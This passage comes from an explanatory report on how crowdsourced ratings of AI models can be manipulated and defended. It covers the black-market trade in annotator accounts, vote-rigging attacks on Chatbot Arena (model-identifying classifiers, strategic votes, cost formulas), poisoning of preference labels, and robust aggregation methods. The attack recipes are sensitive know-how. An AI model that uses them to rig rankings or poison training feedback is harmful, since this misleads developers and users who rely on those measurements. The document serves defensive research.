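A personhood credential is meant to prove that somebody is a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed these credentials as a way to tell people from AI systems online.

*Personhood Credentials* (2025), a study of how to design such credentials, describes three parties: the user, an issuer and the service the user wants to join. The issuer first checks that the user is a real person. It must also check that the user does not already have a credential, for example by scanning their iris, to stop anyone from collecting many. The user then shows the service a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that they hold a valid credential without revealing anything else about it.

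A developer could use this to allow one rating account per person without collecting names or passports. The developer would learn less about users than it does from an identity check, but the issuer might still have to handle iris scans or other sensitive data, so users would have to trust the issuer instead.

The credential does not prove that its owner is using the account. People who sell access to a passport-verified account could do the same with a credential.

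#### Payment records

A developer that pays annotators can check whether several accounts send their earnings to the same place. With chatbot feedback, it could count only ratings from paying subscribers. If a subscription cost $20 a month, 1,000 accounts would cost an attacker $20,000 a month.

Payment records are weaker evidence of who does the work, because an account owner can receive the money and pay somebody else without the developer seeing it. Counting only subscribers' feedback would exclude free users and link each person's ratings, and possibly private conversations, to a bank card.

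### The trade in annotators' accounts

People get around these checks by buying annotators' accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation by two journalists into the sale of accounts for Outlier and similar platforms. Outlier asks new workers for a local phone number, photo identification and tax details. It pays more in some countries than others, so workers in lower-paid countries have a reason to use accounts from Europe or North America.

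Posing as a man in Spain, the journalists joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 people. A trader with a Kenyan phone number, who called himself Felix, offered to open an Outlier account using the Spanish man's phone number and identity document. Felix used a residential proxy, a service that makes an internet connection seem to come from a home in another place. He said he obtained ten working accounts a day. The journalists stopped when Outlier asked for the identity document.

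They then advertised for people to work on an account in return for 40% of its earnings. One person who replied said he already worked on a Canadian account and received 50% from its owner. Another said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

In these arrangements, the account belongs to a real person who has a genuine document and receives the payments. Checks on the document, phone number and bank account could all succeed even though someone else was rating the answers.

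The evidence that the traded accounts worked is limited. The journalists paid one seller $100, but he demanded another $50 and never delivered the account. The other traders offered only their own claims and some screenshots. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that all its workers must pass identity checks, and that it looks for suspicious behaviour and deactivates accounts when necessary. If the trader was telling the truth about the blocked accounts, they suggest that these measures sometimes work.

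Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake AI training accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the journalists reported them.

The buyers in these reports wanted wages, which gave them a reason to do the work well enough to keep the account. None of the reports describes anyone buying accounts to poison a model, but an attacker could buy from the same sellers, and a manager with 40 accounts could tell a whole team how to label a particular subject.

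### Raising a model from fifth place to first

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives the most detailed estimate of what a large attack would cost. Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the developers of Chatbot Arena, the public site where visitors compare two unnamed models, to find out how easily somebody could change the site's ranking.

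The attacker first has to work out which models wrote the two answers. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's name or company more than 90% of the time for every model tested, but Arena already discarded votes from conversations that mentioned model names. Huang and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to recognise each model's writing.

The researchers collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models. For each prompt-model pair, they trained a classifier on how often each word appeared in the answers. With the best types of prompt, such as maths problems or questions in Chinese, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate for the models tested. Using answer length alone gave an accuracy of roughly 63% to 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

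The researchers then simulated the attack using records of about 1.7 million real votes. The attacker sent a prompt, voted for the target model if the classifier recognised it, and otherwise did not vote. The researchers assumed the classifier was right 95% of the time.

Raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, equal to about 0.2% of the recorded votes. But it also took 206,000 interactions, about 66 per vote, because Arena chose models roughly at random and the target appeared in only a small share of comparisons. Raising the same model by one place took 322 votes and 18,000 interactions. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer votes, and the lowest-ranked model in the test needed only 381 votes to rise four places.

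These results come from a simulation of the site in 2024. A newly released model might be easier to attack because Arena shows new models more often. The site's developers said at the time that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

### What would the attack cost?

Huang and colleagues estimate the total cost with a formula:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c_account + N × c_action + c_detector

N is the number of actions (votes or interactions) the attacker needs, and m is the most one account can perform before the site blocks it. The brackets round the number of accounts up to a whole number. The other terms are the price of an account, the price of an action and the one-off cost of building the classifiers.

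If the site has no defences, the attacker needs only one account, and each action costs almost nothing. The remaining expense is the classifiers. Collecting the answers for one prompt costs at most about $2.20, so the study's 200 prompts would cost at most about $440.

A site can raise c_action by refusing to count votes on prompts that somebody has used before. The attacker then needs a new prompt, and a new classifier to go with it, each time. If this applied to all 206,000 interactions, it would add about $453,000:

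206,000 × $2.20 = $453,200

The attacker's cost depends heavily on which prompts the rule rejects. If the site rejected only prompts that had already produced a vote, the attacker could keep sending the same prompt until the target model appeared and then vote once. This would take about 3,127 prompts and cost roughly $6,900. To impose the full $453,000, the site would have to track prompts from people who never voted.

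The defence would also do little against a company promoting its own model. The company could record every answer its model writes and check them for a match with the answers on Arena, or add a hidden statistical pattern, called a watermark, to the model's text. Either method would identify the model without a new classifier for every prompt.

Limiting the number of actions per account raises the attacker's costs in another way, by forcing them to buy more accounts. If the site allowed 100 interactions per account, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts, which would cost $2,060 at $1 each but $412,000 at $200 each, the lowest price Fadilpašić reports for a synthetic identity. A limit therefore works only if accounts are hard to obtain, and it must also be high enough not to annoy honest users.

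Arena already had software to block bots, limits on how fast people could use the site and checks for malicious users. During the study, its developers were also adding logins and reCAPTCHA, Google's test for automated visitors. Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they have to log in, so requiring logins may change how people vote as well as make the site harder to attack.

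### Finding voters with unusual preferences

A site could also look for voters whose choices differ from everybody else's. Huang and colleagues propose a statistical test that uses past votes to estimate how likely an honest user is to make each choice. The probability of a user's whole voting record is then

L = P(x_1) × P(x_2) × … × P(x_n)

where x_1 to x_n are the user's votes. The test turns this into a score, T = −2 ln L, which is high when the votes are unlikely. The site simulates many honest users and calculates how often they score at least as high as the real one. If this happens less than 1% of the time, the site flags the user.

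Suppose honest users choose the stronger of two models 88% of the time, and somebody chooses the weaker one in 5 of 10 comparisons. An honest user would have only about a 0.4% chance of choosing the weaker model that often, so the test would flag this person.

The test caught attackers who always voted for their target model and chose at random between other models. It failed when attackers voted for the model ranked higher in Arena's public ranking whenever the target was absent, because most of their votes then looked normal.

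Huang and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly altered ranking to catch these attackers. The site would add random noise to the models' scores, so that somebody who copied the public ranking would vote differently from people who judged the answers. The site could then compare how likely a user's votes were under the true scores and under the altered ones. Adding more noise made attackers easier to detect but made the published ranking less accurate.

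A developer could test preference labels in a similar way, by comparing each rater's choices with a reward model's predictions. This test would have the same weakness against an attacker who lied about only one subject. Huang and colleagues also concede that no defence of this kind can fully stop an attacker with enough money to hire many real people to vote.

### When a few accounts are enough

All these defences work best against attackers who need many accounts. The false-news attack by Hillel and colleagues used only 100 false ratings, which one user could supply. SybilRank would not help, because that user would not be a Sybil.

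A developer could make an attacker use more accounts by counting only a few ratings from each one. With a limit of 10, the attacker would need 10 accounts to supply 100 ratings. Even at $200 each, these would cost only $2,000, while attacking a well-defended ranking would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The limit would also discard useful feedback from honest people who rate a lot of answers.

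## Can the method of combining reports limit the damage?

One person with a genuine account can pass every check on phones and documents and still send false reports. A company can limit the effect of those reports with robust aggregation, which means combining all the reports so that a limited share of false ones can move the result only a limited amount. Statisticians have simple ways to do this for a list of numbers, such as the speeds of cars on a road. Preference labels are harder to combine this way because a developer rarely has a list of labels about the same thing.

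### Averages that resist false speeds

Suppose five cars cross a road segment at 62, 64, 65, 66 and 68 mph. The mean (the total divided by the number of cars) and the median (the middle value) are both 65. If the fifth car is a spoofed probe that reports 5 mph instead of 68, the mean falls to 52.4 but the median falls only to 64. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest. Discarding one at each end removes the 5 and gives 63.7.

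The breakdown point of a method is the smallest share of false reports that can push its result as far as the attacker likes. One extreme report among a million can do this to a mean, so its breakdown point is practically zero. The median has a breakdown point of 50%, and a trimmed mean that discards 20% of the reports at each end has a breakdown point of about 20%.

Nobody can report a speed below zero, so an attacker cannot push even a plain mean of speeds down without limit. A more useful measure for a traffic map is the share of slow cars that would make it show a jam.

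Waze's rule falls between a mean and a median. Wang and colleagues inferred it by sending a slow group and a fast group of virtual cars past the same point together and varying the ratio from one slow car for every four fast ones to four for every one. Waze displayed a speed only when a road was congested, so they first kept both groups below the threshold, at 10 and 30 mph on the highway. They then raised the fast cars to 65 mph and found that the same formula still predicted the speeds Waze showed:

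speed = (S_major × N_major + S_avg × N_minor) / (N_major + N_minor)

N_major and N_minor are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups, S_major is the larger group's speed, and S_avg is the unweighted mean speed of all the cars. In effect, Waze counted each car in the larger group at that group's speed and each car in the smaller group at the overall mean.

With three slow cars at 10 mph and one fast car at 65 mph, the mean is 23.75 mph, and the formula gives (10 × 3 + 23.75 × 1) / 4, or 13.4 mph. With one slow car and three fast ones, the formula gives 61.6 mph. The table compares the three methods for these and two closer cases.

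| Cars at 10 mph | Cars at 65 mph | Mean | Waze's inferred rule | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 51.3 | 61.6 | 65 |
| 47 | 53 | 39.2 | 52.9 | 65 |
| 53 | 47 | 35.9 | 22.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 23.8 | 13.4 | 10 |

At these speeds, a plain mean would fall below Waze's 40 mph threshold for congestion once slow cars made up more than about 45% of the total. Under Waze's rule, the reported speed would fall below it only once they made up more than half, which is a small improvement. But when honest drivers are in the minority, the rule makes the false jam look worse than a mean would.

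The mean, the median and Waze's rule all fail on an otherwise empty road, because each returns the speed of a single slow car. The median would usually have failed in the Ingolstadt simulation too, where Sybils made up 76% of the users on the roads under attack.

### Why a median doesn't work for preference labels

A traffic map can take the median of reports from cars on the same road segment because they all measure the same thing. Most prompts have only one preference label, so a median can't filter out a false label, just as it can't filter out a fake probe on an otherwise empty road.

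A developer could pay several annotators to judge the same pair of answers and follow the majority. This would multiply the cost, and it would not work for most chatbot feedback, since the developer cannot freely show one user's conversation to other people.

Training combines labels across different prompts, but only honest labels on similar prompts can outweigh a false one, and an obscure subject may have almost no honest labels.

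The usual way of fitting Bradley-Terry scores also behaves more like a mean than a median. It chooses scores so that each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. It never discards a vote for being extreme, and surprising votes have the most influence. When a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down 19 times as strongly as a win pulls it up (0.95 versus 0.05).

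### Moving a model without voting on it

Bradley-Terry scores also depend on one another, so a vote can affect the rank of a model that was not in the comparison. Suppose model A has beaten C in 70 of 100 votes, B has beaten C in 73 of 100, and nobody has compared A with B. B ranks above A until an attacker adds five votes for C over B. That reduces B's record to 73 wins out of 105, or 69.5%, and A moves ahead even though none of the new votes involved it.

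*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) used this effect to make an attack more efficient. Chatbot Arena had over 190 models at the time, so an attacker who voted only when the target model appeared could use only about 1% of comparisons.

The attacker votes in nearly every comparison. A classifier first guesses which models wrote the two answers. The attacker's software then calculates the scores that would result from each of four options (a win for either model, a tie or no vote). It chooses the option that most improves the target model's score relative to the model one place above it. A second version uses only the public scores and estimates how each vote would change them.

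Min and colleagues simulated the attack using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. When the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 places when the attacker voted only on the target. The target still rose 5 or 6 places when it appeared in none of the new comparisons.

A more realistic simulation used 25 models and about 23,000 past votes. The attacker had to rely on the classifier, which identified the right model about 79% of the time. The average gain was 5 places with the full voting records and 3 with only the public scores.

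The researchers also tested a filter that checks votes rather than voters, so the number of accounts the attacker uses does not matter. It calculates each model's chance of winning from past scores and discards the vote if a strong favourite lost. At the strictest setting, which discarded losses by any model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the two versions of the attack still gained 6 and 7 places. They gained 10 and 9 at the loosest setting, where the threshold was 90%.

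The filter can do little about votes between closely matched models, because either result is plausible. It would also distort the results of honest voting. If one model beats another 75% of the time, the strictest setting would discard every honest vote for the weaker model and keep every vote for the stronger one, so the stronger model would appear to win every new vote.

### The connection with the Borda count

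Election researchers know of a similar weakness in the Borda count, a voting system in which each voter ranks all the candidates. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second two and the last one, and the candidate with the most points wins. Fleisig and colleagues cite a finding by Siththaranjan and others that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the choices of people with different preferences implicitly ranks items as the Borda count would. Reward models normally use the same formula, so the weakness matters for preference tuning as well as public rankings.

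A small election shows the problem. Two voters prefer A to B and three prefer B to A, so B wins by 8 points to 7. When C joins, A's two supporters rank the candidates A, C, B, and the other three rank them B, A, C. A now wins by 12 points to 11, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

This could happen in two ways. If C is a slightly worse copy of A, all five ballots may be honest, and whoever entered C changed the winner through strategic nomination. If C is a bad candidate, A's supporters may have voted strategically, ranking C second only to deprive B of points. If they had honestly ranked C last, B would have won by 13 points to 12.

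Fleisig and colleagues tested both tactics on a public dataset of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models, to which strategic voters could add as many as 10,000 more. When the scores were recalculated before every vote, the attack raised 23 of the 55 models by more than 10 places, and some by up to 20.

A much simpler rule worked almost as well. The attacker votes for the target whenever it appears and otherwise votes for the worse of the two models. This rule needs no recalculation, and the attacker only has to recognise the target. It raised some models by up to 15 places and could bring 15 different models into the top five, compared with eight for the more complicated method. Moving up two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes.

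For strategic nomination, the researchers added up to 10 copies of whichever existing model would help the target most. They assumed that each copy would win and lose exactly as the original had. Most targets gained between one and seven places, but one rose from 19th to 4th. The easiest models to move were generally just below a cluster with slightly higher scores.

Some of this may happen without an attacker. When Fleisig and colleagues removed all the models from one family, such as Claude, the remaining models moved by up to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of votes at random accounted for some but not all of these changes.

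The researchers did not try to change the live ranking. They found that the number of false votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, and Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes. The success of the false-news attack on a language model depended mainly on the number of false ratings, so a bigger dataset protects a public ranking better than it protects a language model against that attack.

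### Giving less weight to low rankings

The Pacific island countries of Kiribati and Nauru use different versions of the Borda count. Kiribati uses the ordinary version in some elections, and researchers have documented both strategic voting and strategic nomination there. Nauru gives one point for a first choice, half a point for a second and a third of a point for a third. Fleisig and colleagues cite research suggesting that the same tactics are much less effective in Nauru.

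Nauru's system would have stopped the manipulation in the five-voter example. After C joined, B would still have won, with 3.67 points to A's 3.5. Moving B from second to third on a ballot lowers B's score by only a sixth of a point, while a first choice is worth a full point.

Fleisig and colleagues adapted this idea to Bradley-Terry scores. Their method first ranks the models by how many others they beat head to head. It then gives a model's wins a weight of

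w = (1 − β) + β / r

where r is the model's place in that first ranking and β controls the strength of the change. When β is 0, all wins count equally. When β is 1, a win by the tenth-placed model counts a tenth as much as a win by the first.

The defence reduced the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. It therefore stops some extreme cases without making manipulation harder in general. It also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating. The researchers have not yet tested how well it works against strategic voting.

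### Two votes out of 57,477

A ranking can depend on very few votes even when every voter is honest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model.

Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead, and then recalculates all the scores to confirm that the ranking changes. It may miss smaller sets that would also change the ranking, so some rankings may be more fragile than the results suggest.

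| Data | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball games (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (building websites) | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers using web search) | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

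Removing under 0.3% of the votes changed the top model in all four rankings that used votes from the public. In Chatbot Arena, removing two votes made two versions of GPT-4 change places. In those votes, one of the versions had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Surprising results like these have the most influence on a Bradley-Terry score.

This does not mean that an attacker could change the ranking with two votes. The method picked the two most influential of more than 57,000 votes after the results were in, whereas an attacker can only add votes and cannot choose which models appear. The two GPT-4 versions were also almost tied, so swapping them would matter little to someone choosing a chatbot, though it might matter to a company that wanted to advertise being first.

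MT-bench was much less fragile. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that this is because experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. MT-bench also ranked only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely. Developers who collect preference labels can also use expert judges and carefully written questions, but both cost more than public votes.

### Limiting each person's influence

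*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem of too few reports per item. In systems with very many items, such as online videos, each voter can score only a small number of them. Some items may have no honest scores, and a single malicious voter can then choose the median.

They therefore limit how much any one person can matter. A voting method has what they call L-Lipschitz resilience if removing one voter can never change any item's final score by more than L:

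|score with the voter − score without the voter| ≤ L

It follows that F malicious voters can move a score by at most F × L. An ordinary mean or median does not have this property, but a regularised median does. For each item, it chooses the number z that minimises

z² / (2L) + Σ |z − θ_n|

where θ_n is the score from voter n and the sum covers everybody who scored the item. Minimising the sum alone would give the ordinary median. The extra term pulls the result towards a default of zero. Each voter pulls z towards their own score with a strength of 1, and the extra term pulls it back with a strength of z/L, so one voter alone can move the result no further than L. When hundreds of people score an item, the extra term has little effect and the result is close to the median.

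This could help on an empty road too. Suppose the map's default for a road is its usual speed, 65 mph, and L is 10 mph. One spoofed probe reporting 10 mph would lower the estimate to 55 mph, two to 45, and three to 35. An attacker would need three Sybils instead of one to get below the 40 mph threshold. But the map would also be slower to show a real jam, because the first honest driver to get stuck would lower the estimate by only 10 mph.

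The full method also accounts for people who use the scoring scale differently. It compares the scores of voters who have rated some of the same items and converts them to a common scale, while limiting each person's influence over the conversion.

Allouah and colleagues proved that the method recovers the voters' shared preferences under three conditions: everybody agrees apart from how they use the scale, every two voters have both told apart at least one pair of items, and each item has more than N_0 scores, where

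N_0 = (8/L) × (largest gap / smallest gap)²

The gaps are the differences between the items' true scores, leaving out ties. If the largest gap is four times the smallest and L is 0.1, N_0 is 1,280. Halving L would halve each attacker's influence but double the number of scores the guarantee requires. The guarantee also covers only unanimous preferences. The researchers suspect that no method with such a limit can always recover the preferences of a mere majority.

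They tested the method on invented data with 150 voters and 300 items. In the attack, honest voters scored about 8% of the items, while the malicious voters all submitted the same random scores for every item. A limit of L = 0.1 made the results more accurate than no limit. But random scores are a fairly weak attack, and they did not report a test in which the malicious voters concentrated on a single item.

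The method needs numerical scores as input and produces one score for each item. A developer would have to adapt it to choices between two answers and find a way to limit how much each person could change the trained model. Such a limit would cap the combined influence of a user who sent 100 false ratings, which methods that treat every label separately would not do. The protection would still depend on how much extra accounts cost.

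### Correcting for random mistakes

Other methods change how a model learns from each label. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) assumes that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed, that ε is below 50%, and that the developer knows its value. In practice, the developer would have to estimate ε by trying several values.

Let ℓ be DPO's usual loss for a label, meaning the penalty that training tries to reduce, and let ℓ_flipped be the loss if the label were reversed. The corrected loss is

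((1 − ε) × ℓ − ε × ℓ_flipped) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, this equals the loss the model would have had on the correct label. The correct label appears with probability 1 − ε and the reversed one with probability ε. Averaging the two cases cancels the terms for the wrong label. The coefficients for the correct label add up to (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε, and dividing by 1 − 2ε removes that factor.

For a simplified kind of model, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the trained model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most proportional to

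(1 / (1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of weights and n is the number of labels. This assumes that the data cover the features well. If 10% of labels are wrong, the limit on the shortfall is 1.25 times what it would be with perfect labels. If 40% are wrong, it is five times as high, and the developer would need 25 times as many labels to make up for it.

The researchers added random errors to a film-review task and to Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless answers. Their method was more robust to these errors than ordinary DPO and other corrections. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also found that DPO was vulnerable to reversed pairs. It proposes a different correction, with an extra setting that controls each pair's weight during training.

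Neither correction is designed for an attacker who chooses which labels to falsify. Suppose 1% of all labels are false, but they include almost every label about one company's shares. With ε set to 1%, the corrected loss is about 1.01 times the usual loss minus 0.01 times the loss with the label reversed, so training hardly changes. But the error rate for labels about those shares is close to 100%, far above the 50% at which the theory stops working.

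### Discarding the least likely labels

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a much stronger attacker, who can inspect the whole dataset and then change any share ε of it in any way. The attacker can alter the answers as well as the labels.

Their main tool adapts the trimmed mean to comparisons. A label has no numerical size, so there are no highest and lowest values to discard. The method instead discards the labels that the reward model considers least likely:

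1. Fit a reward model to the labels.
2. Keep the share 1 − ε of the comparisons whose labels have the highest probability under that model.
3. Fit the model again using only those comparisons.
4. Repeat the selection and fitting until the improvement becomes very small.

The method then takes a range of reward models that fit the data about equally well and selects the behaviour whose lowest score across them is highest. This avoids relying on a score that only a few dubious labels support.

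Mandal and colleagues proved limits on the loss, meaning how much worse the result can be than the best possible behaviour. When the honest data cover every combination of features well, the limit grows almost in proportion to the false share, ε. Under weaker conditions, it grows with √ε or, for one version, with the fourth root of ε. When the limit grows with √ε, the developer would have to reduce the false share from 4% to 1% to halve it.

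These results require the reward to be a weighted sum of known features. The strongest one also requires the data to cover every direction well enough that a measure of this coverage is at least five times ε. An attacker who picks an obscure subject is looking for a place where this coverage condition fails. If nearly all the labels about that subject are false, the reward model may treat them as normal, and the method could discard the few honest labels that contradict them.

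The researchers have tried the method only in preliminary simulations of an agent moving around a grid. In the July 2026 version of their paper, they still list tests on large language models as future work.

### Making lies unprofitable

A rater may also lie to pull the model towards their own preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study how to remove this incentive. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by lying, whatever the other raters do.

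One of their examples shows how an ordinary method fails. Suppose one rater cares only about whether an answer is short, and another only about whether it is friendly. Answer A scores 0.5 for shortness and 0.5 for friendliness, while answer B scores 0.75 and 0. If both raters are honest, A's total value to them is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the method chooses A. But the first rater can pretend to dislike friendliness as much as they like shortness. This cancels the second rater's preference, so the method chooses B, the answer the first rater prefers.

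Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single dishonest rater can make the result of one existing method almost as bad as possible by pretending to care strongly about something that nobody cares about.

They also proved that, in the worst case, a fully strategyproof method with k raters can achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with 10 raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a well-known result about elections. In the form they use, the theorem shows that any strategyproof voting rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. Under either kind of rule, an option that almost everybody would prefer can lose.

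The researchers therefore propose a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each rater's preferences separately, as a list of weights for features such as shortness and friendliness, and takes the median of each weight across the raters. If three people want weights of 2, 5 and 9, the median is 5. The person who wants 9 gains nothing by claiming to want 100, because the median stays at 5, and claiming to want less than 5 would move the result further from 9. The developer then allows for errors in the estimates, as Mandal and colleagues do, by choosing the behaviour that does best in the least favourable case.

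With d features and n labels from each of k raters, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), provided each rater's labels cover a wide enough range of answers. The result also approaches the best possible one as the numbers of raters and labels increase. However, part of the error is proportional to k × √(d/n), so if a developer doubles the number of raters, each must supply four times as many labels to keep that part from growing.

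The guarantee assumes that preferences are weighted sums of known features and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. But making an answer shorter may also make it less complete. The paper gives mathematical results but does not test the method on a language model or against real attackers.

The guarantee also covers only one dishonest rater at a time, so somebody with several accounts could still gain by using them together. Because the method has to estimate each rater's preferences separately, it would suit paid annotators who judge thousands of answers much better than chatbot users who occasionally click a thumbs up.

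## What happens when honest people disagree?

Many methods for combining reports treat unusual reports as suspicious. An extreme speed has little effect on a median, and the method that Mandal and colleagues propose discards the labels that are least likely under a reward model. This makes sense on a road, where every car measures the same traffic. But people who judge AI answers may sincerely want different things, so a label that contradicts most of the others may be honest.

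### One speed, many views

A simple model of a probe's report is

y_i = s + e_i

where y_i is the speed that probe i reports, s is the road's true speed and e_i is that probe's error. The equivalent for a preference label is

y_i = v_i + e_i

where v_i is how much rater i really prefers one answer to the other, and e_i covers misreadings and slips. The label records only whether the total comes out above or below zero.

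A road has one true speed s, but each rater has their own view v_i. If a company averages many honest probes, their errors mostly cancel and the average is close to s. The gap between one probe and the average is then roughly e_i, so a large gap suggests a fault, a faked report or, as with the phones in Weckert's handcart, a phone that isn't in a car. For a rater, the gap is (v_i − v̄) + e_i, where v̄ is the average view, so a large gap could come from a mistake, a lie or unusual tastes. Hiring more raters improves the estimate of v̄ but doesn't show which explanation is right.

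Real traffic doesn't fit the formula exactly, because cars queuing for an exit may crawl while those in the next lane drive at full speed. The company can measure such differences with a sensor in each lane, but nothing similar exists for measuring a rater's taste.

A developer can estimate the error in a label by asking the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the repeats. They did so in 74% of cases where they had called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

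Suppose each label matches the rater's settled view with probability q, and the two attempts are independent. The rater then picks the same answer twice with probability q² + (1 − q)². This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8, so about one label in five would go against the rater's own view. This rough estimate comes from ten people, and it may be too high because a rater who changed from a slight preference to "about the same" would have counted as inconsistent.

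### A hundred fakes among the minority

Suppose 800 honest raters prefer answer A to answer B, and 200 prefer B. An attacker then adds 100 fake raters who all choose B. The developer now has 800 labels for A and 300 for B, so A's support falls from 80% to 72.7%. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead falls from ln(800/200), or 1.39, to ln(800/300), or 0.98.

A fake label for B is identical to an honest one, so a filter that uses only these labels must treat all 300 B labels the same way. If it removes every fake, it also removes the labels of the 200 honest raters who chose B. A's support then rises to 100%, 20 points above the true figure, while the attack caused an error of 7.3 points.

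The developer could instead remove 100 of the 300 raters at random, which would bring A back to exactly 80%. But the developer would need to know how many fakes there are and which answer they chose. It would also remove about 67 honest raters and leave about 67 fakes free to rate other answers.

The developer can't even tell from a single round of labels whether a minority exists. If all 1,000 honest raters preferred A but each made a mistake 20% of the time, the developer would also see about 800 labels for A and 200 for B. Asking the same raters again would help, because people who really prefer B would usually choose it again, while most of those who chose it by mistake would switch to A. It would not expose the fakes, who would choose B every time.

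Evidence suggests that real filters make this kind of error. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common ways of finding spammers, people who give worthless answers to earn money quickly. It used two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 19 of the 123 people who had judged 350 items for harmful language were spammers. In the other, 40 of the 207 online workers who had answered 16 questions about their experiences of that work were spammers.

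Each method scored the annotators for reliability, and the researchers removed those with the lowest scores. The methods were most accurate when they removed only 2% to 4% of annotators, and on the workers' survey none of them did better than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% moved the average answers further from those of the genuine annotators. The methods often removed people who disagreed with the majority and left the spammers in.

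Most spammers gave answers that looked much like everyone else's. The few who stood out tended to repeat the same answer, but the filters worked best against people who clicked at random. An attacker trying to stay hidden would probably be harder to find than these spammers, who only wanted to finish quickly. In the example with 1,100 raters, removing 5% would leave at least 45 of the 100 fakes, even if the filter removed only fakes.

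### How often do raters disagree?

Disagreement is common in the datasets developers use for preference tuning. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of about 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of about 12,000 in HelpSteer2. These percentages leave out disagreements where nobody had more than a slight preference.

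The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why people had disagreed. Many disagreements had more than one cause. Answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while factual mistakes and other errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. The two answers were 356 and 53 words long, and a person could prefer either without making a mistake.

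Newer studies also find that raters are often divided. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators each chose one of four labels for each comparison. All three agreed 39% of the time, and all three gave different labels 8% of the time. Random guessing would have produced 6% and 38%. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each of a model's replies, and all five agreed on only about 25% of them.

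These percentages are hard to compare, because a larger group is less likely to be unanimous. With an 80–20 split, three randomly chosen raters would all agree 52% of the time, and five would all agree 33% of the time. The rate of unanimous agreement can therefore be low even when most people are on the same side.

Some of the disagreement comes from people's values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. For somebody struggling with a loss, for example, one answer might offer religious comfort and another secular advice. People's choices varied widely within every country.

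The researchers also gave the prompts to 21 AI models. The values in the models' English answers matched those of only 41% of the people. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model, often none of them expressed traditional values. Raters who want such an answer can't choose it if no model has written it, so the dataset will contain few honest labels in its favour. An attacker who prompted models to write such answers could supply most of the labels about them.

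*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed 1,500 written responses from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most popular request, but only 49% of people mentioned it. Most other qualities were each requested by fewer than a quarter of people, and some people wanted safety restrictions that others rejected. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness doesn't necessarily prefer falsehoods, so these figures measure people's priorities better than they measure direct conflicts between people.

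### A limit on secure learning

The example with 1,100 raters also shows why no better formula would solve the problem. Even if the developer knew that exactly 100 raters were fake, but not which answer they chose, the same labels could have come from two different groups of honest people.

| | If the fakes chose B | If the fakes chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Honest raters who prefer A | 800 | 700 |
| Honest raters who prefer B | 200 | 300 |
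| Labels the developer sees | 800 for A, 300 for B | 800 for A, 300 for B |
| True honest support for A | 80% | 70% |

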